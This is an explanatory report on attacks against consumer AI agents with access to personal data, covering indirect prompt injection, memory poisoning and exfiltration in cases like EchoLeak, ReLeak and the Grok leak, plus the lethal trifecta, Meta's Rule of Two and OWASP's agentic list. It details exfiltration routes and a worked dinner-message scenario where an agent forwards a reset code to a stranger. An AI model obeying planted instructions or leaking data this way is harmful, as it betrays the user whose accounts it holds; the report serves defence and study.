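# Security of consumer AI agents with access to personal data: threat models, standards and their limits

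## What is a personal AI agent, and how can a stranger's text take it over?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person by using tools and that person's data and accounts. It can read email, search files, open web pages, send messages, book a table and, in some products, pay for things. It is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

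Users give such an agent orders in ordinary language. Mail, documents and web pages are also in ordinary language, and other people write them. Anyone who can get a message into the inbox or a paragraph onto a web page can therefore try to give the agent orders too. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it requires neither a stolen password nor a flaw in the mail service.

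While a chatbot can help draft an email, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system, built on a language model, that takes in inputs from its environment, keeps state between turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment by calling tools or communicating with other agents. A bare model takes one input and returns one output, so according to Chu, filtering both is enough to protect it. An agent has many more places where hostile text can get in and do damage.

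### The main forms

Most of the personal agents that large technology companies launched in 2026 run on the company's servers and connect to the user's mail and calendar. Google's Gemini Spark works with Gmail, Google Docs and outside services such as Instacart and OpenTable, as CBS News described in *Why Google's Gemini Spark AI agent could be a game changer*. Meta's Muse followed in the United States in September. Users can connect it to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps and revoke that access at any time, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*. OpenAI released Dots the same month. In October Anthropic opened a waiting list for Claude Duet, which can connect to more than 6,000 apps and check the user's accounts every few hours without being asked, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal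 AI agent*.

A browser agent uses web pages as a person would, by clicking and typing. Claude in Chrome, for example, takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation.

Other agents run on the user's own computer. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program for macOS, Linux and Windows that its owner messages through apps such as Telegram or iMessage. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it runs with full access to the machine. It can execute shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These categories overlap a good deal. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw and gave each user's agent a virtual machine (an emulated computer in the cloud), and Claude Duet has its own browser.

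### The working loop

All of these products run some version of the same loop.

1. The user makes a request, such as "book the Airbnb that Bob recommended".
2. Software around the model assembles the context, which is the whole body of text that the model will process. In OpenClaw a component called the gateway gathers the chat history, the permitted tools and the agent's "skills" (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and then calls the model, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes.
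3. The model produces text. If that text has the form of a tool call, for example a search of the inbox for messages from Bob, the surrounding software carries it out.
4. The tool returns content, perhaps an email or a web page, and the software adds it to the context.
5. The model processes the longer context and produces the next action, which may be another tool call or an answer to the user. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the job is done.

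A stranger's text enters at step 4, when the returned email is added to the same context as the user's request. The agent's next action depends on both.

The Airbnb request comes from *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls the agent's process an "on-the-fly" loop, because the agent plans and acts within seconds or minutes, whereas conventional software for the same work would go through weeks of design and testing. Improvising is useful when, for example, Bob's email only links to a shared document with the real booking details. An agent that can change its plan will open the document, while one with a fixed plan may not. But the same flexibility lets a malicious email redirect the agent, so the paper treats the inbox as an untrusted channel.

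### What the agent can do in the user's name

None of this would matter much if the agent could only talk. It can act because it holds, or can reach, the user's credentials.

When a user connects a mail account, the mail service usually issues an access token, a digital credential that lets software act on the account. The token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. A scope for sending mail typically doesn't distinguish between a reply to a friend and a message to someone the user has never heard of.

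A browser agent may not need a token. Websites keep people signed in by storing a small file in the browser, so an agent that controls the browser can use every account that is signed in there. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, an agent attached to the user's existing Chrome profile "can act as you" on any site that profile can reach. OpenClaw's developers recommend a separate profile for the agent, if possible with browser sync and password managers switched off, since a password manager would also let the agent use stored passwords.

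Agents on the user's machine can also access local files, some of which contain further credentials. OpenClaw stores its API keys (long strings that identify a program to an online service) and tokens in plaintext configuration files, according to *ASTELD* (2026). *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and leaking such files in full.

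Some suppliers keep the user's passwords and sign-in tokens away from the model. Claude Duet, for example, never sees them directly. This protects against the agent leaking a password, but it does less to prevent misuse of an account, because the agent can still act through the connected account.

An agent's memory can prolong the effect of an attack. OpenClaw stores what it has learned about its owner, along with a description of how it should behave, in text files that it loads into the context at every session and updates by itself. An attacker who gets a sentence into one of these files, a technique called memory poisoning, can influence later sessions unrelated to the original message. Chu describes a case in which a document from a routine web search corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing odd to notice during either the search or the task.

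### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers try to label the user's words as instructions and everything else as data. OpenClaw, for example, wraps text from outside in markers that identify it as untrusted. But the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

In an SQL injection attack, someone types code in SQL, a common database language, into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately, so the database cannot treat the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models cannot be fixed this way because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments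 of words) and predicts the next token. A marker that labels a passage as untrusted is just more tokens, so it makes the model less likely to obey the passage but does not rule that out.

Developers also train models to give the user's instructions priority, and this has helped. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page describes the newest models as substantially more resistant than older ones but does not present the problem as solved. David C wrote in December 2025, before some of that progress, but his argument is about how the models work and does not depend on any one model's score. Better training makes a successful attack less likely, but it does not create a boundary that users can rely on.

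The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first people mostly used it for the direct kind, in which the attacker types to the model and tries to get it to break its content rules or reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect kind, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the victim's assistant is likely to retrieve and needs no direct access to the assistant. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when the text was invisible to the human reader. They also listed other routes, including emails, images, text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat, and a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

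Personal agents barely existed when Greshake and colleagues predicted attacks in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions and follows them by looking up personal data and sending emails. Researchers have since carried out such attacks on commercial products.

### The dinner message

Suppose a user has an agent that can read her mail and can send mail without asking her each time. A friend writes to ask whether she is free for dinner on Saturday, and she tells the agent to answer him.

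To prepare for a moment like this, a stranger has gone to an online shop where the user has an account, entered her email address and clicked "forgot password", so the shop has sent a reset code to her inbox. He has also sent her an email that mentions Saturday, which makes it likely to turn up in a search. Further down in the email, he has written a passage for any assistant that may be processing the mail, worded as a routine instruction to forward the latest reset code to an address he controls.

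| Stage of the loop | What happens | Authority in use |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks the agent to answer her friend about Saturday | Her own login to the agent |
| Context | The software gives the model her request and a list of mail tools | The same login |
| Tool call | The model calls for a search of recent mail about Saturday | Her token, with permission to read mail |
| Returned content | The search returns the friend's message and the stranger's, and both enter the context | The same token |
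| Next action | The model follows the planted passage and searches for the reset code | The same token |
| Next action | The model sends the code to the stranger's address | Her token, with permission to send mail |
| Next action | The model accepts the dinner invitation and tells the user that it has replied | The same token |

The stranger never logs in to the user's mail. The mail service checks the token sent with each call, finds it genuine, current and within its scope, and carries out the request. The shop then receives a correct code and lets the stranger choose a new password. Reset codes expire, so he needs some luck with the timing. But he can request a new code as often as the shop permits, and an agent that checks the inbox on its own schedule gives him more chances.

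Chu counts this pattern, in which harm comes from a combination of individually authorized actions, among the features that set attacks on agents apart. The user did want an agent that could search her mail and send messages. The developer Simon Willison calls the underlying mixture of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out "the lethal trifecta".

An agent taken over by a stranger's text is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority for them. Engineers can normally fix such a program by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because the check would have to rely on the same model that the attacker is trying to confuse. He advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, and says an LLM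 may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

It also wouldn't help to have the agent ignore every request that arrives by mail, because the friend's message is a request too. If he had asked the user to book a table for four and send him the address, she would probably want the agent to do it. His message differs from the stranger's in whether she would approve of the action, and no token contains that information.

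Prompt injection can take over an agent without bypassing any login, policy or sandbox, so conventional access control has in a sense worked as designed. In May 2026, OpenClaw's security guide listed reports of such attacks among those its developers usually close without action. That is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it leaves users exposed to the attack.

### Why a consumer is not a small company

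A company that adopts an agent can put someone in charge of it. With Claude in Chrome, an administrator can restrict the agent to a list of permitted sites. Private users mostly get advice, such as Anthropic's recommendations to keep the agent off sensitive sites and consider a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This advice is hard to follow for someone who wants help with email, because the agent needs access to a sensitive account to do the job.

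At home, then, security depends heavily on the default settings. OpenClaw's *Security* overview calls its defaults conservative, and in some respects they are. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and in most chat apps an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of a response. These settings control who can talk to the agent, but the stranger in the dinner example writes to the user, who then asks the agent to read her mail.

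A company may also have people who watch for attacks. David C, writing for security professionals, recommends logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and investigating calls that fail, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. In a household, nobody reads the log. It is hard to know which attacks consumers notice. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 related to security. Together with 180 issues from the project's bug tracker, these suggested recurring failures at trust boundaries more than isolated bugs. The small number of posts is not evidence that attacks are rare, since victims who don't notice an attack have little reason to post.

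For an agent that a company's staff share, OpenClaw's guide recommends a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts, not signed in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager, because mixing personal and dedicated accounts exposes more personal data. A consumer can hardly separate her accounts this way, because the inbox that holds her dinner plans also holds messages from her bank, her doctor, her children's school and possibly her employer, and receives the reset codes for most of her other accounts.

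## What have such attacks achieved against real assistants?

Researchers have used indirect prompt injection to get emails, files, chat messages and personal details out of assistants made by Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from their demonstrations. Criminals have also started writing instructions for AI systems, but most of their attempts have been crude. There is little sign so far of consumers losing data this way.

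The useful facts about each case are where the hostile text entered, what the agent could reach, how the data left, and which protection failed.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant. To answer an employee's question, it searches her mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and her employer's internal sites, and adds what it finds to the model's context. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, published an attack on it called EchoLeak. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

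EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only had to use the assistant as usual. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker only had to email the employee, from any address. The email stayed in the mailbox until one of her questions led Copilot to retrieve it. The researchers wrote it to match many common workplace topics, so they didn't have to guess what she would ask.

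Once the email was in the context, the attacker could use its instructions to make the model draw on anything else there, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched. This was less than the whole mailbox, but Copilot fetches what is relevant to the employee's work, and the attacker could have the model pick out the most sensitive item.

Getting the data out was harder, because Copilot had no direct way to write to an outsider. But its answers could contain images, which a browser fetches automatically, and an image's web address can carry extra text that the server records. In EchoLeak, Copilot put the stolen data into such an address. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, most of them its own, but an approved Teams service would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

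Several protections failed. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which could pass for ordinary instructions to an employee. The filter that removes outside links from answers missed the image address, and the list of approved domains allowed it. Copilot normally cites the material behind an answer, but the email could suppress that citation.

Ravia sees a more basic fault behind all of these, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". Text from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it, which is another case of the confused deputy. Aim Security sells protection against such attacks, so its claims about EchoLeak's importance deserve some caution. But *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes the attack as the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system.

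Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft said no attacker had used the flaw to reach sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

On 3 December 2026 the same team, which had become Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security, published three more zero-click attack chains against Copilot under the name ReLeak. As before, an attacker sent an employee an email, Copilot processed it as part of a normal request, and Microsoft's classifier failed to stop it. Copilot could then retrieve emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to see. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the three chains differed in how they sent the data out.

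| Flaw | How the data left | Patch date in 2026 | Public CVE record at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it | 15 November | Number reserved, no details |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot created a document containing a web address with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software opened the address | 11 November | Number reserved, no details |
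| CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server, despite restrictions on network access | 17 September | Published, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10 |

The researchers reproduced the second chain with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. They did not show all three chains running together, and Cato said it knew of no affected customers. Its researchers complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. To its credit, Microsoft patched all three flaws before publication. But the complaint is partly justified, because the 2025 patches blocked particular routes for data to leave, while an email could still give Copilot instructions. Features that create documents and run code then opened new routes. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test their malicious prompts, and attackers who do the same may find the next route more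 easily.

Copilot serves employers, and the data at risk here was mainly corporate. But a personal agent can be attacked the same way, since anyone can send email to a private mailbox too. In August 2026 researchers described an attack that made Copilot give up a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). The stranger in the dinner example wants something similar. An administrator would not have helped much, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

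The more important lesson for consumers is probably how data can leave an assistant. In the dinner example, the stranger relies on the agent's permission to send mail, which a cautious user might switch off. EchoLeak needed no such permission. An assistant that can only read a user's mail and show her answers can still leak a reset code if something in those answers, or in the software that processes them, contacts an outside server.

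### Claude and Grok

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can remember details from a user's earlier chats and open web pages. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited this combination in an attack he named The Memory Heist, which White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) dates to 9 July 2026.

Paul set up a website that showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic had already blocked the obvious way to steal data, in which the model adds private data to a web address and then opens it. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's tool for fetching pages was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Anthropic's search tool had returned. Software enforced this rule, so it applied even if the model followed the hostile text.

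The one exception was that the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site offered Claude a series of links, and the ones Claude followed spelled out private data letter by letter. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

This is a small amount of data compared with a mailbox, but it would help someone write a convincing fraudulent message. Willison had been impressed by the tool's design, with good reason, since the rule did block the simple version of the attack. Anthropic has since closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. The fix makes the assistant less useful, as such fixes usually do. An agent under a rule this strict could not open the shared document linked in Bob's email unless the user typed in the address herself.

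Memory poisoning can work on Claude too. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a test in which hostile content got Claude to store invented facts about the user, such as a job at NASA, in five of ten attempts. The model identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether it should store the memories in every attempt, including the five in which it stored the false facts. Unlike the invented job, a false note about where to send invoices would be harmful.

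In August 2026, xAI's assistant Grok leaked a user's data after the user asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions from researchers at the security company Adversa AI, and Grok responded by opening a web address with the data in it. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the address contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt from the conversation. Grok showed no warning and did not ask for confirmation.

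The attack reached only the current conversation, although press accounts described stolen chat histories. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes it as a controlled demonstration and reports no confirmed mass breach. A single conversation can still contain very private information, and Adversa's own demonstration used a chat about the user's health.

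Input filters missed the planted instructions because the page carried them in encrypted form. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) also describes this method. Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and then treated the result as trustworthy. Adversa also found no effective limit on where Grok could send data after it had read an untrusted page. This second failure was more serious, because a filter will always miss something.

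A comparison with Google's Gemini supports this reading. RBC-Ukraine's *Grok може злити хакерам ваші чати* (2026) reports that the same technique got Gemini to produce content it normally refuses, but that the researchers could not use it to steal data, as they could with Grok, because Gemini's code tool has no direct access to outside websites.

An agent limited to approved domains can still leak data if one of those domains accepts uploads or fetches pages for anyone. Suppliers naturally trust their own domains, but these can have the same weakness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, allows outgoing traffic only to a list of domains. Willison (2026) described in January how the security company Prompt Armor got files out through Anthropic's own service for developers, which was on the list. The agent uploaded them to an account that the attacker controlled.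 EchoLeak sent data out through Teams, and one of the ReLeak chains used Bing.

### Browser agents and agents on the user's computer

An instruction on one page can send a browser agent to any other site where the user is signed in. In October 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published two such flaws in AI browsers. In one demonstration, whose log Willison (2025) quotes, the agent goes to Gmail and checks the user's recent email. A conventional browser stops code on one website from reading another site's pages, but that does little here because the agent visits Gmail as the user would. The agent can then send what it reads to the attacker by opening a web address or filling in a form. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether the affected companies had fixed either flaw.

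At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity Labs presented attacks on AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, some of them zero-click. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) lists stolen data, compromised accounts and unauthorised actions among the results. The OECD's AI-generated summary also mentions significant harm to users, but that claim would need better evidence than a conference presentation. The range of vendors is more useful to know, because it suggests that the weakness belongs to this type of product.

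For OpenClaw, the clearest case involving real users is the leaking control panels that Brian Krebs found. An attacker could get in and take data out through the panel itself, without prompt injection. The gateway's default limit on connections was evidently not in force. Anyone who took a user's tokens from the leaked files could act on her accounts directly, without tricking her agent.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on the user's computer, as OpenClaw can, so an attack on it gives an idea of what injection could do on a machine running OpenClaw. The researcher Johann Rehberger set up a web page and asked Claude Code to summarise it. In up to 80% of his attempts, the agent ran his code on the machine, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The agent was in Auto Mode, its default setting since mid-August 2026. An attacker who can run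 code on a computer can search it for saved passwords and private files that were never in the assistant's context, and may be able to install software that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

### What criminals have done so far

In April 2026 Google published a study of injections already on the public web. Its threat-intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known forms of attack. Google (2026) reports that false alarms overwhelmed the early searches, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to discuss them. The study did not cover social media, which Google left for later.

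Most of the genuine prompt injections Google found came from individual site owners who seemed to be playing pranks or running experiments, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some sites tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the computer, but Google thought such simple commands were unlikely to work. SecurityWeek reports that Google found none of the advanced methods researchers had published and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale.

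Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is fast, but the percentage doesn't show how many malicious pages there were to begin with, and growth from a small base can look dramatic. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

The method can also miss attacks. A search for known patterns will tend to miss new ones, and an archive of public pages contains no private email, which both EchoLeak and ReLeak used to get in. A page that shows its instructions only to one assistant, as Paul's did, would look harmless to the archive's crawler. The scan also ended before Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents, Muse and Dots, so it can't show whether those launches gave criminals more reason to try.

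The security company Forcepoint did a similar search and, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tooling. Shared templates are weak evidence of that at most, because people also copy each other's pranks.

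Email provides firmer evidence of criminal intent. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) describes a phishing campaign, found by researchers in August 2025, whose messages looked like ordinary password-expiry warnings but contained hidden instructions for AI systems. The instructions were meant to confuse the tools that security teams use to sort suspicious mail, so that the message would reach its human target. The senders already expected software to read their email first. A personal agent that reads the inbox would also read such messages, and it has access to the user's accounts.

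The lack of confirmed victims is only somewhat reassuring, because victims can't easily tell that they were attacked. In most of these demonstrations, the user saw a normal answer, or at least no warning, while her own assistant or its supplier's servers sent out the stolen data in a request. The supplier may be able to find traces of that request in its logs, but outsiders usually can't verify what it found.

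### How researchers report the flaws

A researcher who finds such a flaw normally reports it privately to the supplier, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Many suppliers pay for valid reports through bug-bounty programmes, often on platforms such as HackerOne. A flaw that the supplier accepts as a vulnerability may also get a CVE number and a severity score out of ten.

The security company Varonis found SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that exposed emails and calendar entries after a single click. Because Copilot is a cloud assistant, Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. This helps people who never update software themselves. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its score on the standard severity scale was 6.5, or medium.

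The time vendors take to fix these flaws varies considerably. EchoLeak took about four months. CoSnitch, another Copilot flaw found by Varonis, took about eight, from December 2025 to 18 August 2026, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Adversa reported the Grok leak to xAI on 3 June 2026 and received an acknowledgement but no date for a fix. It followed up twice in August, got no response, and published on 20 August while the attack still worked. SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, declined to comment. Because publishing an unfixed flaw carries some risk for users, Adversa withheld the working text of the attack.

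Suppliers reject some reports because they do not regard the behaviour as a flaw. In October 2025 Rehberger reported a way to get data out of Claude through Anthropic's file service, the same kind of route that Prompt Armor used against Cowork three months later. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025), it said that such flaws were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup". When he reported the Claude Code attack, Anthropic told him that the agent was working as designed. Adversa did not report its Gemini findings to Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes attacks that only get a model to break its content rules.

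OpenClaw's developers set a similar limit on which reports are in scope. Such policies spare a supplier many differently worded reports of the same problem, but a report that the supplier closes as out of scope may leave no public record.

A more serious accusation is that suppliers have paid for some reports and then issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory. The cases here don't confirm it. Anthropic paid Paul nothing for The Memory Heist, saying it had already found the flaw internally, and EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three ReLeak chains have CVE numbers. But the public may learn little from a CVE number. Two of the three ReLeak records were still empty when Cato published ReLeak, more than two weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaws. CVE records also don't notify the people affected, which is a matter for breach-notification law.

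## How do existing threat models describe the attacker and the harm?

A threat model describes what a system should protect, from whom, and under which assumptions. OpenClaw's developers apply one when they close a report of prompt injection without action, and so does Anthropic when it tells a researcher that Claude Code worked as designed. If a supplier doesn't publish its threat model, it is hard to tell what its security claims cover.

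A usable threat model names the assets at risk and the attacker's position, knowledge and goals. It also marks the trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system, and lists what it leaves out. In the dinner example, the assets are the reset code and, through it, the user's account at the shop. The stranger can send her email but can't log in to anything of hers. He knows her address and guesses that an agent reads her mail, but he can't watch the agent work. The important trust boundary runs between her request and the messages the search returns. A threat model for this attack could reasonably leave out malware on her laptop or a dishonest mail provider, since those problems need other remedies.

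Exclusions from a threat model matter most when someone quotes a test result. Even if a defence stopped every attack in a test, criminals can use attacks that the testers' threat model excluded.

### The lethal trifecta

The simplest threat models for agents are rules about capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An agent with all three can easily be tricked into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them, which is very similar to the dinner message.

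Willison makes no assumption about how clever the attacker is or how well the developer has trained the model. He expects somebody to find wording that works, and he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because that is a failing grade in web security. Under this assumption, a user can judge the risk by checking what her agent is able to do, such as send email. She doesn't have to predict how it will respond to every message a stranger might write, which is impossible.

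A mailbox supplies two parts of the trifecta because it holds both the user's private messages and messages from strangers. The third part is external communication, which for Willison includes sending email, loading an image (as in EchoLeak) and showing the user a link to click. By this definition, most assistants that read email and show formatted answers probably have all three capabilities.

Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect AI applications to tools and data sources, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. Suppliers have mostly fixed reported leaks promptly, according to Willison, by blocking the route by which data could leave, but none of them can do this for a combination that a user has put together. Even a single tool may be enough. The MCP server for GitHub, a service where programmers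 store and discuss code, could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that an outsider could see.

The trifecta covers only data theft, which Willison himself calls its one problem in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An agent that can't send anything to the attacker might still follow instructions in a stranger's text to delete the user's mail or cancel her train ticket.

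### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends the idea to such actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

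Meta applies it to a hypothetical "Email-Bot" that faces nearly the same attack as the agent in the dinner example. A spam message contains instructions for the bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The designer can prevent the attack by removing any one of the properties.

| Property removed | Meta's way of removing it | Effect on the dinner message | Cost to the user |
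|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The agent processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The stranger's email never reaches the model | No help with mail from anyone new |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent works in an isolated environment, such as one for testing | The agent has no reset code to find | No help with her real mail |
| Free communication | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The code can't go to the stranger's address | Extra work whenever she writes to someone new |

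Restricting the recipients suits this example best, because the friend can get his answer without any approval. But the planted text could still make the agent write to people on the list. Meta mentions phishing messages to the victim's friends as a possible attack, and a list of trusted recipients would let those through from the user's own address. The designer also has to block ways of sending data out without email, such as image addresses.

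Several useful assistants satisfy the rule. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses freely but runs in a sandbox with no signed-in accounts. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a similar "logged out mode" in October 2025, which Willison called very smart. Another of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details. It satisfies the rule if it asks before every reservation or payment and opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. A designer can also change the agent's combination of capabilities during a session. For example, the agent might look up restaurants on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the user's calendar.

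Meta's rule fits the agents that companies now sell to consumers less well. An agent that reads incoming mail and acts on accounts while the user sleeps has all three properties. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to such background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Less than a year later, it launched Muse, which can connect to email and payment apps. Under Meta's rule, an agent with those connections shouldn't act without supervision.

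An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. If it can read everything but can't send or change anything, a stranger's text could still make it tell the user that her bank wants her to call a certain number. Meta counts misinformation in the agent's answer among the "lower consequence" outcomes that the rule doesn't cover, but a user who makes the call could be seriously harmed.

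Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with both could do damage without any private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. That answers the objection, but somebody then has to decide which systems matter. In a household, these might include the family calendar, the thermostat and a teenager's social media account.

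The rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but OpenClaw loads its memory files into every fresh context. A false note saved while the agent was reading a stranger's email can therefore reach a later session in which the agent has private data and can send mail, even though that session contains no stranger's message. Designers who apply the rule need to treat memory as an untrustworthy input too.

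Even so, Willison considered the rule the best practical advice for developers who have no reliable defence against injection. The rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Its main weakness for consumers is that it rules out unsupervised use of the product many of them want.

### Catalogues of threats

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten lists of software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says hundreds of experts helped shape the list. Four of its entries apply directly to personal agents.

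The OWASP list begins with agent goal hijack (ASI01), in which malicious content alters an agent's objectives or decision path, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. In tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02), an agent uses legitimate tools harmfully because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive permissions or poisoned input. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers agents that reuse, extend or leak inherited access. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes memory and context poisoning (ASI06) as planting false knowledge in an agent's memory, its context or the documents it draws on, which can affect other sessions and agents.

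OWASP gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack. The dinner message is another, but it also involves tool misuse, because the agent searches for the code and sends it. Arguably it is identity abuse too, because the agent uses the owner's token for someone else. If the planted passage also got the agent to save a note for later, memory poisoning would apply as well. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, which may remind a developer who has thought only about hostile email to look at memory, but the categories are less helpful for deciding where in the system to put a protection.

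Chu makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that lists sorted by type of attack can group together threats that need different defences. For instance, a mathematically crafted disturbance to a model's input and a document that poisons an agent's memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but developers have to address the first in the model and the second in the software that manages memory. Such lists also treat attacks as instantaneous, although a planted memory may do nothing for weeks.

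Chu sorted 116 research papers by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to have an effect. Some papers were placed in more than one category, making 144 placements in total. Only 6.3% of these were for slow attacks on the outer layers, which include coordination between agents and the wider market in tools. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general finding that researchers have concentrated on fast attacks.

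As a remedy, the agentic list introduces a principle called least agency. The security company Aikido explains that developers should grant an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency also limits what it may do on its own initiative. In the dinner example, the agent might be allowed only to reply in the friend's thread, which would deal with goal hijack and tool misuse. Its token could exclude unrelated mail and expire once the reply was sent, to counter identity abuse. The software could also refuse to save anything from a task that involved a stranger's message, to counter memory poisoning. The supplier would have to do all of this, because consumers can rarely set permissions so finely.

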